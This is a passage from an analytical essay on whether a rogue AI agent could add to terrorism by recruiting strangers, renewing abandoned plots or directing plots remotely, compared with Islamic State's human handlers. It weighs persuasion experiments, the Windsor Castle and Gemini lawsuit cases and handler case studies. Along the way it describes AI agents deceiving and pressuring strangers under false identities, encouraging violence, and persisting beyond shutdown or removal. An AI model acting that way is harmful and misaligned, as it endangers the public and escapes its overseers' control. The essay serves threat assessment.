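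Pressure from the agent can also backfire. Someone who has decided against murder but keeps receiving messages about it has a strong reason to tell the police, who would then learn about both the agent and the plot. A local model gives him no such reason because it doesn't contact him.

### Changed circumstances

Plotters may give up because they get a job, have a child, start drinking heavily or move away. The former white supremacists interviewed often gave such changes as reasons for holding back. None of the datasets counts these changes separately, for the same reason they miss most abandoned plots.

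A local model has no effect on a plotter who has stopped using it. A rogue agent could write to him again a year later, when the job or marriage that led him to give up the plot might be over. Keeping in touch would take the agent very little effort, so it could add a few plots even if most people never resumed theirs. But it would have to guess whose lives had gone wrong again. People whose lives had gone well would have families and careers to protect, and some would show the message to the police.

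## Recruitment by an agent that makes the first contact

An agent that can write to someone who has abandoned a plot can also write to someone who never considered one. A local model can do neither, and better open-weight models will not change that, because the people an agent might recruit are not yet looking for help.

Unsolicited contact could have three effects, each changing a different quantity in the invented chain. The agent might reinforce an intention that somebody already has, which would raise the share who persist. It might convince someone that violence is justified, which would increase the number of people drawn to violence. Or it might bring someone to act who already thought so but would otherwise have done nothing, which would raise the share of the people drawn to violence who start a plot.

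A local model can also reinforce an intention, but it has no effect on people who never install one. For those people, the baseline is the human recruiters, recommendation algorithms and commercial chatbots that already reach them.

### Why some researchers expect automated recruiters

Kenneth Yeo, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, makes the most direct argument about recruitment by AI agents in RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026). He starts with how much work human recruiting takes. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who had joined Islamic State in Syria, won followers at home through Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016. His informal, personal style reportedly helped radicalize people involved in an attack on a bar in Selangor. But personal attention takes time, so one recruiter can give it to only a few people.

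Yeo expects "agentic proselytisers" to remove the limit on how many people a recruiter can reach. Such an agent would look for people who seem vulnerable, approach them under invented identities, keep up a personal conversation with each, and direct them into private extremist groups. He doesn't think this would change how radicalization works.

In Yeo's argument, human extremists deploy these agents, choosing the goal and leaving the routine work to the software. He does not discuss agents without an owner. If lone extremists can run their own automated recruiters, a rogue agent would be one more among many.

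Yeo thinks AI is already persuasive enough to recruit people but still lacks a way to make credible first contact, which requires accounts on the platforms where people talk. He also says there is no evidence so far of anyone using chatbots for radicalization in an organised way. He proposes forbidding AI agents to contact people unprompted and making platforms link each account to a real person. Such rules would probably hinder a rogue agent's first contact more than that of an extremist's agent, because an extremist can open an account in his own name and hand it to the agent.

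Less is known about whether agents would approach strangers on their own initiative. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that test agents had used false identities to pressure a stranger. That makes deceptive contact by an agent more believable, but pressuring a stranger is very different from choosing to recruit terrorists.

*Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst et al., 2026) also covers AI systems that nobody designed for recruitment. It divides radicalization into four stages. In the first, exposure, recommendation algorithms show people extreme material because it holds their attention. During reinforcement, personalised feeds and like-minded groups strengthen the new views. During group integration, extremist networks, AI companions and swarms of bots give the person a sense of belonging. A few people go on to the last stage, violent action.

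The framework combines existing research and does not test how much any of these systems contributes. Milan Obaidi, one of the researchers, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) that digital systems exploit or amplify people's needs "in ways we do not yet fully understand". He also says AI "does not create radicalisation out of the blue", and he considers people who are already isolated, aggrieved or unsure of who they are to be most at risk.

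A rogue agent would have little influence over the first two stages, because the platforms control the recommendation algorithms. Its many copies could be more useful in the third, where they could pose as a circle of friends who agree with one another. The target might never learn that none of these friends existed. Someone could ask a local model to play the same friends, but he would know that he had invented them.

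### How well AI persuades strangers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

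| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Except for the random panel members, the humans competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters spent about eight paid hours researching the issues. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points when they returned. Among people who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human.

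The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

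This creates a problem for an agent posing as human, because a new acquaintance who immediately answers every message with 300 words of facts will soon look like a machine. If it wrote at a human pace, it would lose its advantage over the best human persuaders but would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater with extra coaching. Few extremist groups have such a person, and none has thousands of them available at all hours.

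In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

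*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models talked to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

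The petition experiments also support treating belief and action separately. Across versions of the AI, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signatures. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but gained the fewest signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If the same holds for extremism, which nobody has tested, a recruiter would get more plots from sympathisers who had never acted than from people it had to convert.

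### From a donation to a killing

Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected pound costs almost nothing, and most people would approve of it. A mass killer, by contrast, risks death or life in prison and has to overcome the reluctance to kill that former extremists describe. No ethical experiment can measure how many people an AI could persuade to attempt a mass killing. Opinions are a poor substitute measure, even among extremists. *Using Deep Learning Neural Networks to Predict Violent vs. Nonviolent Extremist Behaviors* (Braddock, 2025) describes extremist attitudes and violent behaviour as "rarely collinear", meaning that the two seldom rise together.

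One experiment did ask about political violence directly. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,042 people in the United States who suspected a conspiracy after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. Some talked to an AI that tried to argue them out of it. Their belief in the theory they had described fell by about 7.5 points out of 100 compared with people who discussed an unrelated topic, but their support for political violence did not change.

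The experiment shows that a conversation can change a belief connected with a political killing without affecting support for such killings. It doesn't show what would happen if an AI deliberately tried to raise that support. The AI in the experiment was arguing about a conspiracy theory, and support for violence was already so low, averaging about 12 in the control group, that it could rise much further than it could fall.

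Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they gave participants another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation and could no longer detect any effect on how much participants donated. A plot that takes months would outlast most of the influence of one conversation. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but the researchers did not test that.

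Average effects also predict very rare behaviour poorly. Suppose that willingness to kill follows a bell curve across 10 million people, and that 100 of them are willing enough to act. Moving everyone a tenth of a standard deviation towards violence, a smaller shift than the one in the conspiracy experiment, would raise that number to about 156. If only 14% of the shift lasted, as with opinions in the follow-up survey, the number would be about 106. If the conversation moved only people in the middle of the curve, it would stay at 100. The average could be nearly the same in each case, so we cannot use experiments on ordinary people to estimate how many killers a given amount of persuasion would produce.

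### The man at Windsor Castle

Two real cases come closer to violence than any experiment does. In both, the man opened the chatbot himself, so neither shows an agent making the first contact. They are useful for the narrower question of whether a chatbot turned either man towards violence or only confirmed what he already intended.

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so. Three days before the attempt, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

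Chail had planned the attack for months before he first spoke to the chatbot, so it did not give him the idea. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) records that he conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He applied for military and police jobs that spring, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, about three weeks before he joined Replika on 2 December.

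The chatbot may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. A psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions, and one who treated him thought his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Chail also said that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor". The app therefore went a little beyond confirmation, because it gave him a new reason to accept his own death. But he was already suicidal and had been hearing encouragement from imaginary figures for years, so he might have found a similar reason without it.

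The same chatbot may also have helped to stop Chail. Earlier in December, Sarai had said that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, decided that he was not a killer and walked up to an officer. Hilliard accepted that account. The app was built to be agreeable, and it had also told him that he could bring the attack forward. A rogue agent working towards the attack would only have encouraged it, so the case may understate what such an agent could do.

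In 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots. Yeo similarly thinks that in their case and Chail's, chatbots amplified existing beliefs. According to an analysis from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, this sort of unintended acceleration is more likely to cause harm than AI-generated propaganda. Another analysis, from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, suggests that long and emotionally responsive conversations could speed people along familiar routes into extremism with nobody directing the process, though the evidence does not prove a single causal pathway.

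*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* tried to measure how often AI companions go along with violent talk, using simulated users with seven different ideologies and three types of companion on a platform called Ourdream AI. In 28% of the interactions, the simulated user progressed to explicit violence and the companion did not actively discourage it. Companions with dominant personalities posed the greatest risk. They encouraged Islamist and accelerationist users the most, and most often calmed down far-right users and incels, men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show whether the companions' responses make real people more dangerous.

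### The allegations about Gemini

In the second case, Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who used Google's chatbot Gemini. Google disputes the claims, and everything in the next paragraph is an allegation.

According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint says that Gemini convinced Jonathan Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. On 29 September 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims*, Gemini allegedly sent him, armed with knives, towards Miami International Airport, where a truck was to deliver a humanoid robot that would house his AI wife. He was to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy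 all records and witnesses, according to an Associated Press report by O'Brien (2026). No attack took place. The chatbot then allegedly urged him to take his own life, and he died on 2 October.

If this is accurate, Gemini supplied the enemy, the mission and the reason for it, which is much more than confirming an existing plan. The New Republic draws the same conclusion and argues that chatbots could start unsuspecting people on the way to radicalization. But "radicalization" doesn't quite fit what the complaint describes. Gavalas apparently wanted to rescue someone he loved, and any deaths would have been a consequence of the rescue. Someone in that state might do something terrible once, but he has not adopted a cause, and a recruiter could not rely on him to choose the target it wanted.

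The allegations also come from the plaintiff's side, which selected the messages that help its case. The order of events matters a great deal, because if Gavalas raised the idea of a secret war and Gemini went along with it, the case looks more like Chail's. The full conversations and psychiatric evidence like that in Chail's case could settle this.

In a passage that CBS News quotes, the lawsuit alleges that Google designed Gemini to "never break character" and to keep users engaged through emotional dependency. It does not accuse anyone of wanting an attack. On that account, the danger comes from an ordinary commercial product that hundreds of millions of people might use. A rogue agent that set out to cause violence could be far more dangerous per conversation and still add few cases, because it would have only a tiny fraction of the conversations.

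### Friends, attention and authenticity

There are good reasons to doubt that an unknown AI could recruit many people. Violent movements often draw in new members through friends and relatives, who can vouch for a recruit, shame him if he backs out and go with him to the attack. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion only between strangers, and acknowledge that AI's advantage over human persuaders may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. A brother's blunt objection might outweigh months of well-argued messages from an AI. These doubts are weaker for people with nobody close to them, and for teenagers, given how 764 has drawn children into cruelty through strangers they never met.

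Getting people's attention is probably a bigger obstacle. The researchers paid participants to sit through the conversations, whereas a stranger's message has to compete with everything else on a person's phone. Both Hackenburg teams suggest that, outside a paid study, the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit AI's influence more than its skill at persuasion does. Someone who answers an extremist stranger and is still talking a week later probably found the ideas attractive to begin with. The agent's audience would therefore be small but made up largely of sympathisers, who were the easiest to move to action in the petition experiments.

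A further objection is that a recruiter's appeal depends partly on who he is. Wanndy's followers admired a man who had gone to Syria and presented himself as a religious authority. An AI has never risked anything for a cause. Recruits may discover the lie if it claims to be a fighter, and may care little about its approval if it admits to being an AI.

The evidence for this last objection is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Chail asked whether Sarai loved him only because it was programmed to. The chatbot replied that it was "a robot through and through", but he remained devoted to it. People can evidently become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, but trusting one as an accomplice is harder, particularly for extremists who worry that any new contact may be an informant.

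### Searching a large population

Even if nearly everyone ignored or rejected the agent, a few people in a large enough population might not. A human recruiter could not make ten million attempts in a lifetime, but software could, so even a success rate of one in ten million might produce a recruit.

Suppose a population of agents contacts 10 million people. One in 100 replies, one in 100 of those is still talking after several weeks, and one in 1,000 of those starts a plot he would not otherwise have started. That leaves 100,000 replies, 1,000 long conversations and one new plotter. All these rates are invented, and the least is known about the last. If that last rate were one in 50, there would be 20 new plotters, nearly as many as the 22 a year that Sageman counted across the West.

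If one person in 1,000 reported the first message, the search would send platforms 10,000 reports for one new plotter. If platforms closed each account after it had contacted 200 people, the agents would need 50,000 accounts. Yeo's missing step becomes a major obstacle here, because the agents can't persuade anyone until they have an account from which to send a message.

If the agents approached only people who already expressed extremist views, and such people were 100 times as likely to become plotters, the agents would need to contact 100,000 people instead of 10 million. At the same rates, they would cause 100 reports and need 500 accounts. But extremist views predict who will attack very poorly, as the specificity problem implies. Human recruiters and the police are also most likely to have already found the people who express such views in public.

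Police stings are limited evidence that such people exist, since some extremists do join plots that an undercover officer helps along. Many had already talked about violence before they met the officer, which again suggests that a stranger's main effect is to mobilise sympathisers. An officer can also meet suspects in person, hand over what appears to be a weapon and spend months on a single suspect. An agent could only send messages and perhaps money, for as long as the recruit was willing to engage with it.

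Human extremists could run the same search with their own agents, and they would find it easier to open accounts. Rogue agents could search more than those extremists would pay for or have time to organise, and could continue after the extremists were arrested. Whether this led to attacks would depend on what happened after the first few weeks. By then, a person who had needed a stranger to suggest a plot would have had little time to become committed to it, and the effect of the early conversations would already be fading.

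## Directing a plot from a distance over months

Islamic State's remote handlers are the closest human precedent for a rogue agent that stays with a plot after making contact. From 2014 to 2017, these handlers, mostly in Syria and Iraq, wrote to sympathisers abroad and tried to turn their enthusiasm into attacks. They could direct several people at once, most of whom they had never met. To keep these recruits committed to a plot, the handlers could usually send only messages, and occasionally money or supplies.

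They had one large advantage over any AI agent. They belonged to an organisation with an army and territory, and many of their recruits wanted to join it.

### What the handlers supplied

Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who went to Syria while on bail, became the best known of the handlers. *The Reach of ISIS's Virtual Entrepreneurs into the United States* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) describes how he coached Munir Abdulkader, a young man from Ohio. Abdulkader had hoped to travel to Syria, but Hussain steered him towards an attack at home, gave him an American soldier's name and address, and suggested that he kill the man. Abdulkader asked about details such as the soldier's working hours and the choice of weapon. Hussain answered and encouraged him at each step until the FBI, which had an informant in the plot, arrested Abdulkader.

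Abdulkader could now get answers to most of his practical questions from an uncensored local model, but it would not have Hussain's standing. Hussain had left Britain to join the group he promoted, and sympathisers treated him as an authority on religious questions as well as practical ones. One man in New York asked him whether a friend was allowed to die attacking the police, and Hussain said yes. People who had once looked to a famous preacher for such permission could get it from a fighter in a private chat.

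Handlers also offered publicity. They asked plotters for a video or written pledge that Islamic State could release after the attack, so that the public would see a stabbing by an unknown man as the work of a feared organisation. Andrew Zammit, who studies jihadism in Australia, wrote in 2017 for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that handlers suggested targets, gave tactical advice and calmed plotters' doubts, sometimes until the moment of the attack. In a small proportion of plots, they also sent money or arranged for somebody to leave weapons for the attacker.

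The handlers' most effective offer may have been membership. Abdulkader wanted to go to Syria, and two other Americans, Emanuel Lutchman and Mohamed Jalloh, had wanted to join the group in Libya. Handlers could tell such people that the border was too dangerous for now, or that they had to prove themselves first. This probably turned some would-be travellers into would-be attackers, which is a bigger effect than answering questions. A rogue agent could not make the same offer, because it has no caliphate for them to join.

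### Two readings of the American cases

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens searched American court records and found 19 people in the United States who had been in contact with Islamic State's handlers. At least eight (21%) of the 38 domestic plots and attacks inspired by the group between March 2014 and March 2017 involved a handler. They called the method a game changer because it took few resources and let the group direct attacks in countries that its fighters could no longer easily reach.

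John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, looked at seven of the same plots and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The only people killed in them were attackers. The most serious was the attack on a cartoon contest in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. One of the two gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages that day with someone overseas, most likely Hussain. A traffic officer with a pistol stopped both men within seconds, and the only other casualty was a security guard, who was wounded in the ankle. Mueller thinks the messages may have encouraged the men but did not make them more competent.

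He also doubts that the handlers controlled anyone. Usaamah Rahim, from Boston, was supposed to help kill the organiser of the cartoon contest. He grew impatient and decided to attack police officers instead, and police shot him dead when he came at them with a knife. Justin Sullivan, an 18-year-old in North Carolina, told Hussain he would soon carry out an attack, but refused Hussain's request for a video because he was saving the filming for something bigger. Another man, in Minnesota, refused when two handlers asked him to carry out an attack.

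About 21% of the American plots in the datasets described earlier had some success. If each of these seven American plots had an independent 21% chance, all seven would still fail about 19% of the time. The absence of victims is therefore compatible with handlers making plots somewhat more likely to succeed, somewhat less likely, or making no difference.

Attacks carried out without a handler are stronger evidence against the importance of handlers. The two deadliest American attacks of the period, in San Bernardino in 2015 and Orlando in 2016, killed 63 people, and investigators found no handler behind either. The attackers admired Islamic State but planned and carried out the attacks themselves. A handler was not necessary for a mass killing, and the people who sought one may have been those least able to manage alone.

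### Lutchman and the three brothers

Lutchman was 25 and lived in Rochester, New York. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced to 20 Years*, he first wrote to a handler in Syria on 25 December 2015, using contact details he had found in an online document. The handler told him to kill people on New Year's Eve. By 27 December they were discussing targets, and the handler had promised to vouch for him and his companions with Islamic State afterwards. The next day Lutchman chose a restaurant as the target. He bought supplies on 29 December, and the FBI arrested him on the 30th, immediately after he recorded a pledge of allegiance.

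He had told the handler that he had some "brothers" who would take part. All three of them were working with the FBI.

Mueller's account makes it difficult to believe the acting US attorney's claim, made after the sentencing, that it would be hard to overstate the danger Lutchman presented. Lutchman had spent most of the previous ten years in prison, was mentally ill and had apparently stopped taking his medication. He had no job or money, and one of the informants gave him the $40 he needed for supplies. The restaurant's owner already knew him as an aggressive beggar and had repeatedly chased him away.

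The handler might have learned some of this by asking. But he had known Lutchman for two days when they settled on the kind of attack, and everything he knew about Lutchman came from Lutchman himself. A person who exaggerates his abilities to a handler will exaggerate them to an AI agent too. The handler could also learn about the three brothers only through a man who already trusted them.

Lutchman's case is also a poor example of directing a plot over months, because the relationship lasted only five days. Without the deadline it might have lasted longer, but he might equally have lost interest.

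### Jalloh, with a handler and without one

Three months later, in March 2016, the same handler made a worse mistake. He introduced Jalloh, a former member of the Virginia National Guard, to a man in the United States, believing that the two would carry out an attack together. The man was an FBI source, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Army National Guardsman Sentenced for Attempting to Provide Material Support*. Jalloh had spent six months in Africa, where he met Islamic State members in Nigeria and decided against going on to Libya. He and the handler had begun writing to each other before he went home, and the handler had arranged for a relative of Jalloh's in Sierra Leone to give $700 to one of the handler's contacts there.

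In Lutchman's case the informants had approached the plotter. Here the handler was deceived first, and he passed the deception on to a recruit who trusted him. Mueller concludes that the handler's contribution to the plot was negative, which seems right. Lutchman's arrest had been public since the end of December, so the handler had good reason to be careful, but the news gave him no way to tell which of his own contacts were informants.

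After an airstrike killed the handler in April 2016, Jalloh continued the plot in meetings with the FBI source. In July he bought a rifle that the authorities had disabled before he left the shop, and they arrested him the next day. His lawyers called his interest in Islamic State a "flirtation", according to NBC4 Washington's *Ex-National Guard Member From Virginia Sentenced to 11 Years for Terrorism*.

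Jalloh left custody in December 2024 and enrolled at Old Dominion University in Virginia. On 12 March 2026, he walked into a classroom, asked whether it was a class for military cadets and opened fire. He killed the instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Shah, before the cadets overpowered him. *What we know about the Old Dominion University gunman* (Elassar, 2026) reports that Jalloh had talked ten years earlier about copying the 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base, and that investigators think the idea may have stayed with him.

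No public account names a handler for the second attack. If there was none, Jalloh killed someone without a handler's help after failing in a plot that a handler had helped to start. Luck and circumstances explain much of the difference. ABC News' *Virginia university didn't know of student's conviction before campus shooting, report says* (2026) describes a law firm's review, which found that the university had never asked him about his criminal history and that his probation officer had not told it about his conviction. Still, his case is a reason not to assume that an intention fades when nobody encourages it. A rogue agent that kept writing to him for ten years might have added only messages that his probation officer could find.

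### More handlers and more deaths in Europe

Handlers appear more often in the European cases. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016) counted 38 well-documented plots and attacks with a link to Islamic State between 2014 and the autumn of 2016, and 19 of them (50%) involved online instruction. The American count also happens to total 38, but it included plots that Islamic State had merely inspired, which partly explains its lower share of 21%.

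Some of the 19 cases are also uncertain. Mueller found that only 13 cases in the study's own list mentioned online instruction, and several of those were marked "likely" or "possible". Three of the 19 involved people who had already fought abroad and may have needed less coaching. Nesser and colleagues themselves thought that, apart from its scale, the threat was less new than most people assumed, although they agreed that handlers were instructing more terrorists online than before.

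The most prolific handler was Rachid Kassim, a Frenchman in Islamic State territory who ran a channel on the messaging app Telegram. He reportedly orchestrated more than half of the 17 plots French authorities foiled in 2016. Investigators also linked him to two attacks that at first looked like the work of people acting alone. In one, a man killed a police officer and his partner at their home near Paris. In the other, two teenagers murdered an 85-year-old priest in his church in Normandy.

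If all of that is right, Kassim was involved in at least 11 plots, two of which killed somebody. That success rate of about 18% is close to the usual one, so on these figures he did not make plotters any better at killing. He may have made more of them try, and 11 plots in a year is a lot for one man with a phone. But nobody knows how many of the 11 would have existed without him. The two teenagers who killed the priest lived in different parts of France and had met online only days before, so his circle probably mattered there, though one of them had already tried twice to reach Syria.

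Few deaths have followed remote coaching compared with other kinds of attack. Mueller lists three fatal cases among the European plots with online contacts. Two are linked to Kassim. The third is that of Amedy Coulibaly, who killed five people in and around Paris in January 2015, but he had belonged to a jihadist network for over a decade and had little need of a coach. Mueller leaves out the woman Sid Ahmed Ghlam murdered in 2015 while preparing to attack a church on handlers' instructions. Including her, the cases account for nine deaths. The attacks in Paris in November 2015, in Brussels and in Nice killed about 250 people. Islamic State had trained and sent the Paris and Brussels attackers, and nobody has shown that a handler directed the Nice attack.

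Remote direction seems to have worked much better when the people at the other end were trained, knew each other and had earned the group's trust in person, as with the men who attacked Brussels. They also reported to superiors in Syria by encrypted message. Belgian investigators later found audio briefings the cell had recorded for those superiors, the last one from the day before the bombings, as the Combating Terrorism Center noted in an interview with a former White House adviser. A rogue agent would have to work with recruits more like Lutchman.

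### Two plots that lasted for months

In the longest example of coaching, Islamic State handlers spent 17 months trying to get a small group of sympathisers in Hyderabad, India, to commit an attack. They arranged for someone to leave the group a bag of pistols, but the pistols were too rusty to use. They also sent a video with instructions, which the men could not follow. The police had been listening to the group's phones and arrested its members before they hurt anyone. The suspects then told the police everything they knew.

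The handlers were very persistent, and an AI agent could easily match them. But their persistence didn't help, because the men lacked skill and working equipment and the police were watching them. Keeping a plot going for longer gave the police more conversations to monitor.

In Sydney, the direction lasted about three months and came closer to succeeding. One of Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat's brothers was fighting for Islamic State in Syria, and in April 2017 he put Khaled in touch with a senior member whom the police call the "controller". The group shipped bomb parts to the pair, and the controller guided them in finishing the bomb. On 15 July, Khaled took it to the airport, meaning to put it on an airliner in another brother's luggage, but he abandoned the attempt, possibly because the bag was too heavy. The controller then set the pair to work on a poison gas, but they made little progress.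 These were still allegations when Zammit wrote about them, but courts later convicted both men.

The Australian authorities did not know about the plot until a foreign intelligence service tipped them off on 26 July. They arrested the brothers three days later. So a handler could direct amateurs for months without being noticed, even in a country with capable police. He could also give them a second task within days of the first one failing, which is the kind of persistence that people fear from a rogue agent.

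But the Khayats did not have to decide whether to trust a stranger, because their brother had introduced them to the controller. The controller's most valuable contribution was a parcel, and sending it required an organisation that had explosives and a man in Turkey and was willing to risk both. The police tested a replica of the bomb at several airports, and security staff detected it every time. The controller either did not know that the bomb was likely to be detected or thought the attempt was worth the risk. A stronger model on the brothers' own computer might have warned them about the weight limit.

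### What each side of the dispute measured

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens counted how often handlers were involved in plots, while Mueller looked at what happened when they were. Handlers could be involved in half of all plots without improving any of them. Estimating uplift would require comparing similar plotters with and without a handler, which neither side could do.

Mueller is more convincing about competence. Handlers repeatedly knew little about the plotter or the place, and their instructions could not make up for the plotter's lack of skill. Five of the seven American plotters or groups were also in touch with an informant or undercover agent, who knew the town and could meet them in person.

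He is less convincing when he says that an authority figure who tells someone to stab somebody may provide some motivation, but hardly a substantive contribution. Motivation may be the only thing missing for an attack that needs no skill. The murder of the priest required two young men, a knife and the decision to do it. If Kassim supplied even part of that decision, he contributed more to the murder than any technical adviser could have.

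Handlers also put little effort into each attempt and risk little by it. A method that fails nine times in ten can still be worth using if each attempt takes a few hours of messaging and the group loses nothing it values when the recruit goes to prison. Each attempt would take an AI agent even less effort. But every recruit who went to prison after contacting a handler was a sympathiser who might otherwise have attacked without one, as the attackers in San Bernardino and Orlando did. In the United States, handlers quite possibly prevented more attacks than they caused, by leading the FBI to people it would not have found.

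### The organiser around whom a cell forms

Petter Nesser, a Norwegian terrorism researcher, argues that a jihadist cell in Europe usually forms around an entrepreneur, a committed and often older activist who recruits the others, teaches them what to believe, holds the group together and connects it to an armed organisation abroad. The others join for different reasons. A capable younger follower may admire the entrepreneur, somebody with a troubled past may want to start afresh, and others drift in because their friends have. Without the entrepreneur, these people might share their grievances for years and never act. In *Islamist Terrorism in Europe*, Nesser writes that veterans of foreign wars play a large part in building these cells.

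Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens borrowed the word "entrepreneur" when they called Islamic State's handlers "virtual entrepreneurs", but most handlers did only part of an entrepreneur's job. They taught, encouraged and made introductions, but they did not share meals with the members of a cell, notice who was wavering or settle arguments in person.

An AI agent could do some of this work, such as keeping track of who had agreed to do what, explaining the ideology as often as anyone asked, and talking to each member separately. The rest depends on the entrepreneur being a person the others have observed over time. He has usually fought, been to prison or given up an ordinary life, so his followers know he has taken the risk he is asking them to take. He can also observe his followers in person. After a year of contact with a group, an agent would have a longer record of what each member wrote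 than any human organiser, but that record would contain only what members chose to tell it.

An agent could more plausibly help someone who already organises a terrorist cell, the role Nesser calls the "entrepreneur". These organisers are rare, and they spend much of their time on tasks that software does well. But an organiser would want an assistant he controls, so an agent running on his own computer would suit him better than a rogue one, which might give his followers different orders.

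The entrepreneur's role also matters less than it used to, at least for the simplest attacks. Two-thirds of the American plots in START's data involved only one person, so there was no group to hold together. The role matters most for large, complicated attacks such as those in Paris and Brussels, which killed the most people and which an agent seems least able to organise through messages alone.

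### A handler, an attacker's own agent and a rogue agent

An attacker can now set up an agent that does much of what Hussain did, so we should compare a rogue agent with that kind of agent as well as with a human.

| | Human handler | Attacker-run agent | Persistent rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Divided among several plots, and he has to sleep | Constant, until its owner switches it off | Constant, for many people, whether they want it or not |
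| Memory | What he remembers or saves | A full record of one plot | A full record of many plots, if the copies share it |
| Authority | High, if he belongs to a group the attacker admires | Only what its owner chooses to give it | Low, unless a recognised group vouches for it |
| Judgement of people | Poor when he has only messages | Depends on what its owner tells it | Untested, and limited to messages |
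| Resistance to arrest | Beyond the reach of police, but not of airstrikes | None, because it goes when its owner does | High for the population, less so for any one copy |

Software easily outperforms a human handler in attention and memory, but the attacker's own agent already provides most of that advantage. The difference with a rogue agent is that the attacker cannot shut it down. This may help keep the plot going when he loses his nerve, but it may also drive him to the police.

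The agent's memory of other plots could be more useful. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens noticed that different handlers gave such similar instructions that they seemed to be working from a common script. Handlers in a war zone may have shared what they had learned, and copies of the same software could do so faster. But it would be hard to tell which lessons to draw, because most plots end in an arrest and the police seldom explain exactly how they found out. When an agent loses contact with a plotter, it may be unclear whether he has been arrested, changed his mind or lost his phone.

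A rogue agent falls furthest short of a human handler in authority. Hussain's approval mattered because of who he was and which group he spoke for. An attacker's own agent has no such authority either, since he knows he could have configured it to disapprove. A rogue agent would at least be independent of him, which some people may value. Chail took comfort from a chatbot he had created himself, so a lonely person might well take more from one that appeared to have chosen him. But Chail already had a cause and needed reassurance, whereas Lutchman wanted to belong to Islamic State. An agent could falsely claim to speak for the group, and some recruits would believe it, as some believe undercover officers who make the same claim.

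There is little reason to expect that an agent would have judged Jalloh's new contact better than the handler who trusted him. It might notice a contradiction between two messages sent a month apart. But an FBI source has supervisors to help him keep his story straight, and a real accomplice who is frightened and disorganised may contradict himself often. A handler could avoid this mistake by suspecting everybody, but would then have nobody to introduce.

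The clearest advantage of a rogue agent is that it would be hard to get rid of. Airstrikes killed at least four of Islamic State's leading handlers, three of them in 2015, and the number of American plots with a handler fell to one in 2016. The strikes may have contributed to that drop, but the group was also losing territory and prestige. A population of agents could not be disrupted by killing one person, such as Hussain. But plots continued after the handlers died. Europe had more jihadist plots in 2018, including foiled ones, than in any year before 2015. If attackers could manage without their handlers, a handler that nobody can remove would add less than one might expect.

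### Whether agents can manage anything for months

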